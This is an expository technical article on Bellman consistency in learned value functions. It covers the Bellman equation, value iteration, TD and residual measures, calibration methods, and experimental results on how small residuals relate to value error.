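# Bellman consistency as a measure of coherence in learned evaluators

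## Value estimates, lookahead and the Bellman equation

Bellman consistency is a property of functions that score situations by how well they are likely to turn out. Such a function is consistent when its score for a situation equals the score found by looking one step ahead, applying the same function to whatever can come next, and adding any reward on the way. The condition is named after Richard Bellman, the American mathematician who worked it out in the early 1950s as part of dynamic programming, a theory of decisions made in stages. It now underlies much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards.

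Many AI systems contain a learned evaluator, or learned value function, which is a scoring function trained on data instead of written by hand. A modern chess engine has a neural network that estimates the expected result from a position, and some language-model systems have one that scores a half-finished solution. These scores are hard to check directly, since nobody knows the true value of most chess positions. Comparing a score with the scores one step later is much easier, because it requires only the evaluator and knowledge of what can happen next.

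### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto (2018) present it in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook. A state describes the situation at one moment, including everything about the past that affects the future. In each state an agent picks an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In chess the position is the state and the legal moves are the actions. The natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

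Rewards and values are easy to confuse. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because it might then find ways to take pieces even if it loses the game. Being a rook ahead should raise the *value* of a position, which is the reward expected from there on, but the reward should stay at zero until the game ends.

The goal is to maximize the return, the sum of all rewards still to come. In a task that never ends, this sum can be infinite, so later rewards are scaled down using a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. In a task that is sure to end, γ can be 1, which means no discounting.

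The value of a state under a given policy is the average return of an agent that starts there and follows that policy. Its value under best play is the highest average return that any policy can achieve from that state. Both are facts about the environment, even if no one can compute them. Below, "true value" means either of these quantities, as opposed to an evaluator's estimate of it.

### The two forms of the Bellman equation

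The return from now on is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state on. Averaging both sides of that identity gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy π:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The left side is the value of state s, and the right side is its one-step lookahead value. The lookahead value is an average over actions, weighted by how often the policy picks each one. For each action a, the quantity being averaged is the average reward r(s,a) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. That expected value is the sum, over every state s′ that might follow, of the value of s′ times the probability P(s′|s,a) of landing there.

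Sutton and Barto's chapter illustrates the equation with a five-by-five grid. An agent moves around the grid, losing 1 point whenever it bumps into the edge and earning a large reward whenever it leaves either of two special squares. The discount factor is 0.9. If the agent moves at random, the centre square has a value of 0.7, and its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.4. The neighbours average 0.75, and 0.9 times 0.75 is 0.675, which rounds to the centre square's value of 0.7.

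For best play, the average over actions becomes a maximum:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The right side is now the lookahead value of the best action. On the same board, the centre square is worth 17.8 under best play, which is 0.9 times its best neighbours' value of 19.8. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest lookahead value. When the scores are the true best-play values, this policy is optimal with only one step of lookahead, because the values already account for everything that comes later.

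Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, started from a narrower case, closer to the example below, in which only the final state counts. The value of a state with N decisions left is then the highest value among the states that one decision can reach, each valued with N − 1 decisions left. When decisions have random outcomes, the equation averages over the outcomes of each decision before taking the maximum. In one of Bellman's examples, two gamblers each try to ruin the other, and the value of a state is the probability that the first succeeds.

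A table of values is far smaller than a list of every possible plan. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024) describes a game in which a player has ten turns to transform a whole number between 0 and 99, choosing one of four operations each turn, and the score depends only on the final number. Each starting number has 4¹⁰ possible sequences of operations, just over a million. The table needs only 1,000 entries, one for each number at each turn, and each entry is the highest value among the four numbers the player can move to. For example, the operations turn 23 into 23, 25, 22 or 70, so the value of 23 with five turns left must equal the highest value among those four numbers with four turns left.

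### Why repeated lookahead reaches the true values

The Bellman equation is a condition on values, but it also gives a method for finding them. The method starts with any scores, replaces each state's score with its one-step lookahead value (an operation called a backup), and repeats this for the whole set of states. For best play, this procedure is called value iteration.

Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes, *Value Iteration* (2025), give the standard proof that value iteration works. Suppose every score is within e of the true value. The lookahead value of an action is its reward plus γ times an average of next-state scores. The reward doesn't depend on the scores, so it adds no error. An average of numbers that are each off by at most e is also off by at most e, so each action's lookahead value is off by at most γe. The highest of these values is then also off by at most γe. One full sweep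 over the states therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and k sweeps multiply it by at most γᵏ.

With γ = 0.9, this guarantees a tenfold reduction in the largest error after 22 sweeps. With γ = 0.99 it takes 230.

The same argument applies to the distance between any two tables of scores, so the equation has only one solution. If two different tables both satisfied it, a sweep would leave both unchanged and yet bring them closer together, which is impossible. Van Roy shows that the scores still converge when states update at different times and some update far more often than others, provided that every state keeps updating. The order of updates does affect speed. In one of his examples, a large reward lies at the far end of a chain of states. When all states update at once, the effect of that reward travels back one state per sweep, so convergence takes as many sweeps as there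 are states. Updating one state at a time and using each new score immediately took only one sweep.

Without discounting, γe equals e, so the guarantee no longer shows that the error shrinks. The procedure still works because the process ends. States one step from an ending become correct in the first sweep, states at most two steps away in the second, and so on back to the start. Van Roy works through a shortest-path problem on seven nodes, where arriving earns 70 and each edge subtracts its length. The start node's value is −1 with a horizon of one step, 59 with two steps, which are enough for a route of length 11, and 60 with three, which are enough for the best route, of length 10. Longer horizons don't change the value.

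Win probabilities fit this undiscounted case. In Sutton and Barto's chapter *Dynamic Programming*, a gambler bets on heads with a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, and stops on reaching $100 or going broke. The only reward is 1 for reaching $100, so the value of the gambler's capital equals the probability of winning. With $50, the best bet is the full $50, so the value is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4.

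All of this assumes that one can visit every state. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of 2018. So engineers train a network on a tiny fraction of the states and rely on it to generalize to the rest. The network's architecture does not force its score for one state to agree with its scores for the states that follow.

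### A worked example

In an example game with three decision points, A, B and C, the player can move from A to either B or C. B leads only to an ending worth 0.30, and C only to an ending worth 0.45. All values are chances of winning, so each ending can be pictured as a lottery with known odds that decides the game. With no discounting and no reward before the end, the best-play Bellman equation reduces to the rule that a state's value is the highest value among the states that can come next.

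Suppose a learned evaluator scores A at 0.60, B at 0.50 and C at 0.40, and scores both endings correctly. The Bellman residual in the last column is the score minus the one-step lookahead value, so it is positive when the score is higher than the lookahead value.

| State | Leads to | Evaluator's score | One-step lookahead value | Bellman residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B or C | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
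| B | an ending worth 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| C | an ending worth 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

At A, one-step lookahead compares the evaluator's scores for B and C and takes the higher, 0.50. B and C each lead to a single ending, so their lookahead values are the values of those endings.

Looking two steps ahead from A compares the two endings, which are worth 0.30 through B and 0.45 through C. The lookahead value of A therefore falls to 0.45, and the best move switches from B to C. Play ends after these two steps, so 0.45 is also the true value of A. A player who follows the greedy policy goes to B, because its estimate of 0.50 is higher than C's 0.40, and ends up with a 0.30 chance of winning instead of 0.45. Game engines extend this lookahead over many moves.

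Value iteration makes these scores consistent in two sweeps. The first changes A, B and C to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.45. The second lowers A to 0.45, and a third changes nothing.

### Finding a fault without the right answer

We can compute the residual at A from three of the evaluator's own scores: 0.60 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.40 for C. We don't need to know what the endings are worth to compute it, or to conclude that at least one of the scores is wrong.

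Wentworth explains this kind of check with a simpler example, a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. Each number in the sequence is the sum of the two before it (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8), and the program saves time by storing its results in a table, or cache. Suppose the cache is corrupted and three neighbouring entries read 3, 5 and 11. At least one entry is wrong, because 3 plus 5 is not 11. We can detect the error using only those three entries and the addition rule, without knowing that the last should be 8 or checking the rest of the cache. Wentworth calls a cache coherent when every such local relation holds. If the first two entries of a coherent cache are correct, all the others are too.

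The check has two limits that also apply to evaluators. A failure shows that at least one of the three entries is wrong, but not which one. Replacing 3 with 6, for example, would make the entries 6, 5 and 11 pass. The check can also miss errors that come from wrong starting values. A cache that begins 2, 2, 4, 6, 10, 16 satisfies the addition rule everywhere, although every entry is double what it should be. For an evaluator with no rewards along the way, the values of the endings serve as the starting values.

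Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the same idea to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. When a player has only one legal move, as at B and C, the position should have the same score before and after it. Across 400,000 forced moves, with a modest search behind each score, the engine's evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of cases, on a scale from −1 to 1, and by more than 0.1 in 0.4%. They also compared scores before and after the engine's own recommended move, which is closer to the situation at A. In one position from a master-level game, the engine's estimate of Black's winning chance fell from 68% to 0% after that move. At least one of those estimates must be badly wrong, and a human can tell this without knowing the correct evaluation.

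The evaluator in the example is both wrong and incoherent. Its value error, the gap between a score and the true value, is nonzero at every state, since A is 0.15 too high, B is 0.20 too high and C is 0.05 too low. Its scores also fail to fit together at all three states, which bears on whether choices based on them serve any single goal. But a single state can have a value error without a residual, or a residual without a value error. If A's score were lowered to 0.50, its residual would be zero, though the score would still be 0.05 too high. If it were lowered to 0.45, the score would be exactly right, but the residual would be −0.05 because B's inflated score still feeds into the lookahead. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) restates the standard result that, for a fixed policy with discounting, the residual is zero everywhere if and only if the value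 error is zero everywhere. Nobody can check every state in a game the size of backgammon, so there the evaluator's accuracy and coherence have to be assessed separately.

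## How disagreement with lookahead is measured

Computing an exact Bellman residual requires knowing the probability and reward of every possible next outcome. These are known in chess because the rules fix the result of every legal move. The operator of a robot or a recommender system usually has only a log, which records one outcome for each action taken. Most measures of disagreement use such a log, and none recovers all the information in the exact residual.

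### From single transitions to an average

The temporal-difference (TD) error needs the least data. It takes one observed transition, from state s to state s′ with reward r, and compares the score of s with the target that this transition gives:

δ = V(s) − [r + γV(s′)]

The Bellman residual at s is the average of δ over the outcomes that can follow s. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, only one outcome can follow, so the residual equals δ, as Fujimoto and colleagues note.

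Chance makes the TD error differ from the true residual. Suppose a state leads to a certain win or a certain loss with equal odds, and an evaluator scores the three states 0.5, 1 and 0. All three scores are correct, but the TD error is −0.5 when the win comes up and +0.5 when the loss does. Over many visits to this state, the errors average out to the true residual of zero. However, in a large environment the same state may never come up twice. Averaging across different states doesn't help either, because a state scored too high can cancel one scored too low.

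Squaring each TD error first prevents the cancelling, but it also counts luck as inconsistency. The coin-flip state has a mean squared TD error of 0.25 with nothing wrong anywhere. In general, at any one state,

average of δ² = (residual)² + variance of the target

The variance term depends on the evaluator's own scores for the next states, so it can't be subtracted as a constant. An evaluator can therefore lower its mean squared TD error by scoring the win and the loss closer together. Sutton and Barto work this out for the same coin flip. With the correct scores, the squared error is 0.25 on the first step and 0 on the second, an average of 0.125. If the winning state gets 0.75 and the losing state 0.25, the squared error is 0.0625 on both steps, so the wrong scores have the lower average. The residuals do identify the correct scores, which have residuals of zero, while the wrong scores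 have residuals of −0.25 and +0.25 at the last two states. Patterson, White and White (2021), in *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*, cite this bias as a reason not to train on squared TD errors.

A log also reflects the policy that produced it. Suppose the policy being evaluated picks an action 80% of the time, but the logging policy picked it 20% of the time. The log then contains too few transitions with that action, so the usual correction, importance weighting, counts each one four times. Large weights make the estimates noisy, and the correction can't work for actions that never appear in the log.

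### The double-sampling problem

We want the square of the average TD error, but averaging squared samples gives the average of the square. Two independent draws of the next state would fix this, because the product of their TD errors averages to the squared residual. For the coin flip, the four equally likely pairs of draws give products of 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which average to zero, the correct squared residual.

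Ordinary experience supplies only one draw of the next state, because the agent can't return to the same state and draw again. A simulator that can rewind solves this problem. The problem doesn't arise in a deterministic environment, because both draws would be the same.

Patterson and colleagues show how the problem arises in training. The gradient of the squared residual with respect to the evaluator's weights is twice the product of two averages over possible next states, the average of δ and the average of its gradient. If training uses the same sampled next state to estimate both, it follows twice the average of the product instead, which is the gradient of the mean squared TD error. In the coin-flip example, this moves the evaluator toward 0.75 and 0.25.

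An algebraic identity removes the need for a second draw of the next state. For any number y, the largest possible value of 2yh − h² is y², and it occurs at h = y. Let y be the residual at a state. If y is 0.2, then h = 0.2 gives 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04, which is 0.2 squared. Because y is not squared in 2yh − h², a single sampled TD error can replace it without introducing bias. This method requires training a second function, h, to predict the residual at each state.

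Any other choice of h gives a number below y², so an imperfect h understates the disagreement. If h can't represent the residuals in some part of the state space, the measure barely counts them there. The older projected Bellman error has this problem because it restricts h to the same limited form as the evaluator. If the evaluator is a weighted sum of fixed features, some choice of weights always brings the projected error to zero, even when no choice brings the residual to zero.

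### When no amount of data is enough

Sutton and Barto prove that the residual is sometimes impossible to learn from any amount of data. Their proof compares two processes that run forever and involve no choices. In one of them, state X gives a reward of 0 and leads to Y. From Y, the process is equally likely to return to X with a reward of +1 or stay in Y with a reward of −1.

The other process has two states, Y₁ and Y₂, that look the same to the evaluator. X gives a reward of 0 and leads to Y₁ or Y₂ with equal probability. Y₁ always gives a reward of +1 and returns to X. Y₂ always gives a reward of −1 and then leads to Y₁ or Y₂, again with equal probability. An observer who can't tell Y₁ from Y₂ can't distinguish the two processes from their data, because any given sequence is as likely in one as in the other.

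If an evaluator scores every state at 0, the residual is zero everywhere in the process with a single Y, because the +1 and the −1 cancel. In the process with Y₁ and Y₂, the residual is −1 at Y₁ and +1 at Y₂. That process spends a third of its time in each of its three states, so the mean squared residual is 2/3. Both processes produce the same data but have different residuals, so no method can work out the residual from the data alone. The scores that minimize the residual also differ. With a discount factor close to 1, the best score for X is 0 in the process with a single Y and about −0.5 in the process with Y₁ and Y₂.

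This result holds only when the evaluator's inputs omit something that affects the future. It doesn't apply to a chess engine that receives the complete position, but it may well apply to a robot with one camera or a company that knows only a few facts about each customer.

Patterson and colleagues address this by letting h use only the inputs that the evaluator receives, and they call the result the identifiable Bellman error. In the example, h must then make the same prediction for Y₁ and Y₂, the average of −1 and +1, so the measure is zero for both processes. Data can now determine the measure, but only because the measure ignores disagreement between states that the evaluator can't tell apart.

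### Largest residual or average residual

Even when the residual for every state is exact, the same evaluator can get different scores depending on how one summarizes them. In the earlier three-state example, the residuals were +0.10 at A, +0.20 at B and −0.05 at C. The largest is 0.20. The average absolute residual is about 0.12 if all three states count equally. If states are weighted by how often the player visits them, the average is 0.15 for the greedy player, who goes from A to B, and 0.075 for a player who correctly goes from A to C.

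Finding the largest residual requires checking every state, since a sample gives only a lower bound. The average residual is easy to estimate, but it hides rare failures. A residual of 0.5 at a state that comes up once in 10,000 steps adds only 0.00005 to the average. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the largest residual bounds the largest value error, and that the average residual over the states a policy visits bounds the average value error over those states.

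Patterson and colleagues call the choice of how much weight to give each state subjective. Someone about to deploy a policy may care only about the states where episodes start, while someone worried about accidents may want extra weight on rare catastrophic states. When the log comes from another policy, the default is to weight states by how often that policy visited them, which can give almost no weight to states where the new policy would spend most of its time. One compromise, emphatic weighting, starts from the states in the log and adds weight to those the new policy would reach from them.

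### Lookahead in a learned model

All of these measures compare scores with what happens in the real environment. Many agents also have a learned model, a trained function that predicts the next state and reward, and can use it to look ahead without acting. When the evaluator's scores disagree with this lookahead, either the evaluator or the model may be wrong.

Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, used this kind of disagreement to measure what an agent doesn't know. The agent takes the evaluator's score for a state as one estimate of its value. It then runs the model forward one step and adds the predicted reward to the discounted score of the predicted next state to get a second estimate. Running the model two steps gives a third, and so on up to n steps, for n + 1 estimates. The model-value inconsistency is the standard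 deviation of these estimates.

At state A in the three-state example, with the true rules as the model, the estimates at depths 0, 1 and 2 are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Each estimate averages over chance, so luck alone does not raise the measure. For example, a correct evaluator with a correct model would value the coin-flip state at 0.5 at every depth.

The more common way to estimate an agent's uncertainty is to train several evaluators from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. Each added evaluator requires more computation. Filos and colleagues instead use a single evaluator and a single model, and get their estimates by looking ahead to different depths. Training brings these estimates closer together on states in the data but does little to make them agree on other states, because each depth combines the two networks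 differently.

The researchers first tested this on a five-by-five grid. An agent moved at random for 500 steps from the bottom-right corner, and they deleted every transition into or out of the top-left corner. Inconsistency was lower in the cells the agent had data on than in the missing corner, and with n = 20 its pattern resembled the disagreement among separately trained evaluators. An agent that always chose the most inconsistent action was more likely to reach the missing corner than one moving at random. To test safe action, they raised the chance that a random action would replace the agent's own from 10% to 50%. An agent that chose the least inconsistent action was still less likely than a random one to reach the missing corner, though avoiding one cell is modest evidence for safety in general.

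The next experiment used five games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically. An agent called Muesli learned from screen images over 100 million frames, and the researchers varied how many distinct levels it trained on. With a five-step lookahead, inconsistency was always low on the training levels and higher on new ones. As the number of training levels grew, inconsistency on the new levels fell and scores on them rose. Drawing one sequence of actions from the policy gave nearly the same measurements as averaging over 100 sequences. However, the researchers had boosted the signal by adding fixed random networks to the evaluator and the reward predictor, so that their outputs would vary more on unfamiliar states.

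The clearest numbers on exploration come from a simulated two-legged walker controlled from images. The original task gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The researchers set every reward below a threshold to zero, so at high thresholds an agent has to walk fairly well before it receives any reward. The base agent was Dreamer, which learns its behaviour inside a learned model. The table gives average scores over three runs, out of a possible 1,000.

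| Agent | No threshold | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 1000 | 720 | 570 | 80 |
| Dreamer with planning | 1000 | 540 | 240 | 40 |
| Planning on the mean of the estimates | 1000 | 860 | 690 | 210 |
| Planning on the mean plus inconsistency | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 330 |
| Planning with separately trained evaluators | 1000 | 1000 | 980 | 280 |

Planning alone made Dreamer worse, so it can't explain the gains. Averaging the estimates explains part of the gains, and the bonus for inconsistency raised the score from 690 to 1,000 at a threshold of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, the standard errors are 50 to 70 points, too large to rank the last three rows with confidence.

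Averaging also helped with planning in MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. On Breakout, an agent that planned with the mean of its estimates scored 22.0, against 13.8 with only the one-step estimate and 4.2 with only the five-step estimate. On Space Invaders, the scores were 97.3, 53.9 and 28.6, in the same order. The mean was ahead on four games and level with the one-step estimate on Freeway. These results support combining the estimates, but they don't show whether the spread between them signals ignorance.

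High inconsistency shows that the model or the evaluator is wrong, but low inconsistency is much weaker evidence that they are right, because both can have the same error. If a game model leaves out a strong reply by the opponent, an evaluator trained on games inside that model will give the same wrong values as the model for positions that are lost in the real game. Dreamer's evaluator can fail in this way because it learns only from the model's predictions. Training a model and an evaluator directly to agree carries the same risk, which is partly why Filos and colleagues kept theirs tied to real data.

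### Bellman calibration

Estimating the residual separately at every state is hard when each state appears once in a log, or never. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask for something weaker. They group together all states with the same score and require the residuals to average to zero within each group:

average of [V(s) − (r + γV(s′))] over states with the same V(s) = 0

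The lookahead uses the rewards and next states that the policy under evaluation would produce. The idea of calibration comes from forecasting, where a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

Scores that satisfy the Bellman equation at every state are calibrated, but calibrated scores can still be far from satisfying it. If half the states with a score of 0.6 have a lookahead value of 0.5 and half have 0.7, the group is calibrated because its average lookahead value is 0.6, even though every state is off by 0.1. A useless evaluator can also be calibrated. If the average reward is 1 per step and γ is 0.9, an evaluator that scores every state 10 is perfectly calibrated, since the average lookahead value is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

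The weaker requirement makes the measure much easier to estimate. The calibration error is the root mean square of the group averages, and squaring an average would normally reintroduce the double-sampling problem. The estimator avoids this by multiplying the TD error from one transition by the average TD error of the other transitions with similar scores. These transitions provide the second independent sample that would otherwise have to come from the same state. When the logs come from a different policy, van der Laan and Kallus combine importance weighting with a fitted model of the lookahead values, and the correction is unbiased if either the weights or the model is correct.

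They also use the groups to repair an evaluator after training. The procedure groups states by their original score and replaces every score in a group with the group's average target. Because the targets depend on the scores, it repeats the replacement several times. The groups never change, so two states with the same original score always get the same new one.

That is the main thing calibration cannot repair. Van der Laan and Kallus make it precise with a bound:

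value error ≤ [√C / (1 − γ)] × (calibration error + refinement error)

The refinement error is the value error of the best predictor that uses only the original score. If the evaluator gives a winning and a losing position the same score, relabelling the scores cannot separate them. C measures how well the data cover the states the policy visits. It equals 1 when the data match the policy's long-run distribution of states, and it grows when the policy spends time in states that are rare in the data.

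In an experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, researchers recalibrated evaluators for eleven policies without retraining them. On separate test data, the calibration error fell to 77% of its original level, but the mean squared Bellman error was almost unchanged, at 100.2%. Recalibration improved the group averages without reducing disagreement at individual states. In synthetic tests where training had stopped too early, leaving the evaluator's scores informative but on the wrong scale, recalibration cut the mean squared value error by about 20%.

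*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (Morimura, 2026) groups states by predicted error instead of by score. If the true value is the sum of two unrelated parts and the evaluator has learned only one, states with the same score differ in the missing part, and grouping by score can't remove any of that variation. Morimura's method uses a small sample from the policy under evaluation to train a second function that predicts the evaluator's error. It then puts states with similar predicted errors in the same bin and adds one correction per bin to the original scores, so two states with the same score can receive different corrections.

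The table shows the root-mean-square value error before and after each kind of calibration, averaged over ten runs. The customer simulation uses a neural-network evaluator, and the last three rows are for simulated robots.

| Task | Original evaluator | Grouped by score | Grouped by predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer simulation | 0.833 | 0.718 | 0.608 |
| Small synthetic task | 0.429 | 0.451 | 0.364 |
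| HalfCheetah | 25.66 | 29.48 | 22.98 |
| Hopper | 4.95 | 5.02 | 4.58 |
| Walker2d | 7.20 | 7.44 | 6.69 |

Grouping by score made the evaluator less accurate on four of the five tasks. On the synthetic task, this was partly because the procedure ran for only three rounds; with ten or more rounds, it improved on the original evaluator. In the customer simulation, the new grouping, by predicted error, works better because it puts more similar errors in the same bin. The spread of the evaluator's true errors within a bin was 64% smaller than the overall spread when Morimura grouped by predicted error, and 36% smaller when he grouped by score.

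Adding the predicted error to each score without binning did about as well as binning on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but worse than no correction on the synthetic task. The error predictor in these experiments learns from TD errors, so it estimates the residual at a state, not the value error. Two states with the same residual can lead to states with very different residuals. Their value errors then differ, and a shared correction can't be right for both. Morimura's bound includes a term for this mismatch, and more data doesn't necessarily shrink it.

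## What a small residual says about accuracy and decisions

Two states can have the same residual but very different value errors, because the later scores used to compute the residual may also be wrong. An exact formula connecting residuals to value errors shows when a small residual is evidence of accurate scores. A related argument gives an upper bound on how much a player can lose by acting on the scores.

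### How residuals add up to a value error

For a fixed policy π, let V be the evaluator's score, V^π the true value, Δ the value error V − V^π, and ε the residual. Replacing V with V^π + Δ in the definition of the residual gives

ε(s) = V^π(s) + Δ(s) − E[r + γV^π(s′)] − γE[Δ(s′)]

where E means the average over what can happen next. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so the first and third terms cancel:

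ε(s) = Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s′)]

The residual is the value error here minus the discounted expected value error at the next state.

Moving the last term to the other side gives Δ(s) = ε(s) + γE[Δ(s′)]. This has the form of a Bellman equation in which the residual plays the part of the reward. Applying it again at s′, then at the state after that, and so on, gives

Δ(s) = E[ε(s₀) + γε(s₁) + γ²ε(s₂) + …]

where s₀ is s and the later states are the ones the policy visits. So the value error at a state is the discounted sum of the residuals along the path ahead.

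In the three-state example, the greedy player goes from A to B and then to an ending worth 0.30. The residuals are +0.10 at A and +0.20 at B. Their sum, 0.30, equals the gap between A's score of 0.60 and the 0.30 the player receives. Jamieson, in a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, calls this the telescoping identity: the start state's predicted value minus the value the greedy policy achieves equals the sum of the residuals along the way.

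A's score is only 0.15 too high compared with best play. The formula also gives this number, provided the residuals are computed for the policy that goes to C. That policy's lookahead value at A is C's score of 0.40, so its residual at A is 0.20. Adding C's residual of −0.05 gives 0.15.

### Errors of the same sign cancel

If the residuals are small everywhere, their discounted sum can't be very large. Fujimoto and colleagues turn this into bounds in both directions. If C is the largest absolute residual, then

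C / (1 + γ) ≤ largest value error ≤ C / (1 − γ)

The same limits apply to averages over the states that the policy visits. With γ = 0.99 and a mean absolute residual of 1, the mean value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

With a discount factor of 0.99, residuals of size 1 can occur with errors as large as 100 or as small as about 0.5. If every score is too high by 100, the lookahead value is too high by 99, so the residual is 1 at every state. Now suppose two states alternate forever, with one score about 0.5 too high and the other about 0.5 too low. Each score and its lookahead value then have errors of opposite sign, so subtracting one from the other adds the sizes of the errors, and the residuals are +1 and −1.

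Residuals tend to be smaller when an evaluator's errors all have the same sign. With a discount factor of 0.99, an evaluator that is 1 too high everywhere has a residual of 0.01 at every state. If each score is instead 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the value errors are just as large, but the average absolute residual is 1, a hundred times greater. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that one evaluator can have both lower residuals and larger value errors than another at every state.

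Without discounting, equal errors in successive positions cancel completely. In chess, a fortress is a position that the weaker side can hold indefinitely. Suppose an evaluator scores every position in a fortress at 0.9 for the stronger side, when the true expected score is 0.5, counting a draw as half a win. Each move leads from one position scored 0.9 to another, so the residual is zero at every move except the last, when the game is drawn by rule. A check on a sample of positions would probably miss that move.

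A fixed number of steps limits how far errors can build up. *CC-AOS* (2026) treats optimal stopping, where each step is a choice to stop or pay to continue. If the final values are correct, the value error with h steps left is at most the sum of the largest residual at each of those steps. In the three-state example, the bound for A is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, twice A's actual error against best play. The bound soon becomes useless in longer problems. With 80 decisions and residuals of up to 0.01, it allows a value error of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1.

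### Missing transitions

All of these bounds need the residual at every state the policy can reach. A log rarely covers all of those states, and if even one is missing, a small residual on the others does not guarantee a small value error.

Fujimoto and colleagues show this with two states. State s₀ leads to s₁, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The log contains only the transition from s₀ to s₁. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an evaluator scores s₀ at 99 and s₁ at 100. The residual at s₀ is 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0, so the evaluator satisfies the Bellman equation on the whole log, although its score for s₀ is off by 99. Infinitely many other wrong pairs of scores, all in the same ratio, also give a residual of 0.

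A correct score can also have a large residual. If the evaluator correctly scores s₀ at 0 but scores s₁ at −100, the residual at s₀ is 99. Once the log includes everything that can follow s₁, only scores of zero satisfy all the equations.

This example is deterministic, so it differs from the double-sampling problem. It requires only a score that no observed outcome constrains, which can occur in an ordinary environment.

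### Experiments on simulated robots

To test whether these problems occur in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues used five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which artificial bodies learn to walk, hop or run. For each task they trained an agent, froze its policy, and then trained neural networks to predict the policy's returns. The networks scored pairs of states and actions, for which the formulas above work the same way. Because the simulator and the policy were deterministic, every TD error was an exact residual.

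The comparison covers three training methods. Residual minimization adjusts both scores in each TD error to reduce the squared error. Fitted Q-evaluation computes the target from a frozen copy of the network, trains the current network toward that target, and then updates the copy. Monte Carlo training fits each score to the return that followed, without using the Bellman equation.

With a million transitions from the policy itself, residual minimization generally gave the lowest residuals and Monte Carlo the highest, but residual minimization typically had the largest value errors. On the Humanoid task, its mean squared residual was 1.11, compared with 45.58 for fitted Q-evaluation, but its value error was 6% of the average true value, compared with 2% for fitted Q-evaluation.

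In a smaller experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of cancelling errors by training on a single run of 1,000 steps, so no relevant transition was missing. On HalfCheetah, residual minimization had a mean absolute residual of 0.41 and a mean value error of 23.39, while Monte Carlo training had a residual of 2.76 and a value error of 2.75. The ratio of value error to residual was therefore 57 for residual minimization and 1 for Monte Carlo training. On Hopper, the ratio for residual minimization was 77, against a theoretical maximum of 100. Plots showed long stretches of neighbouring states with similar errors, which nearly cancel in the residual.

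The researchers then collected data with noisy versions of the policy. A noise level of 0.1 means the agent took a random action 10% of the time and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its other actions. In the table, residuals are mean squares in the task's reward units, and value errors are fractions of the average true value.

| Task | Noise level | Residual, residual minimization | Residual, fitted Q-evaluation | Value error, residual minimization | Value error, fitted Q-evaluation |
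|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 2.02 | 1375.71 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 3.50 | 17.56 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Walker2d | 0.1 | 2.10 | 88.75 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Ant | 0.1 | 5.36 | 838.39 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Humanoid | 0.1 | 0.53 | 137.83 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Humanoid | 0.5 | 0.07 | 483.69 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

Fitted Q-evaluation had a higher residual but a lower value error than residual minimization on every noisy dataset, including those not shown. When the Humanoid data went from clean to a noise level of 0.5, residual minimization's residual fell from 1.11 to 0.07, while its value error rose from 0.06 to 0.63.

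The noise creates the same gap as in the two-state example by making every logged action slightly different from the one the policy would have chosen. The target therefore always uses the score of an action that isn't in the log, and residual minimization can set that score to whatever value makes the residual small. In one test, the researchers trained evaluators for two target policies, one much better than the other. On the noisiest datasets, residual minimization gave both policies the same value.

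Fitted Q-evaluation can't adjust its target in this way, so it has to rely on the network to generalize sensibly to the missing actions, which the network did fairly well here. But its training loss correlated with value error only about as well as the residual did.

The residual can still track value error among evaluators trained the same way. For evaluators trained by residual minimization and tested on data from the policy itself, Fujimoto and colleagues found correlations between residual and value error of 0.74 to 0.99 on the five tasks. For fitted Q-evaluation, the correlations were 0.72 to 0.81 on four tasks and 0.11 on Humanoid. One explanation is that evaluators trained the same way have similar biases, so the amount of cancellation stays about the same. The residual can therefore help with tuning one method on this kind of data, but using it to choose between two methods may lead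 to picking the worse one.

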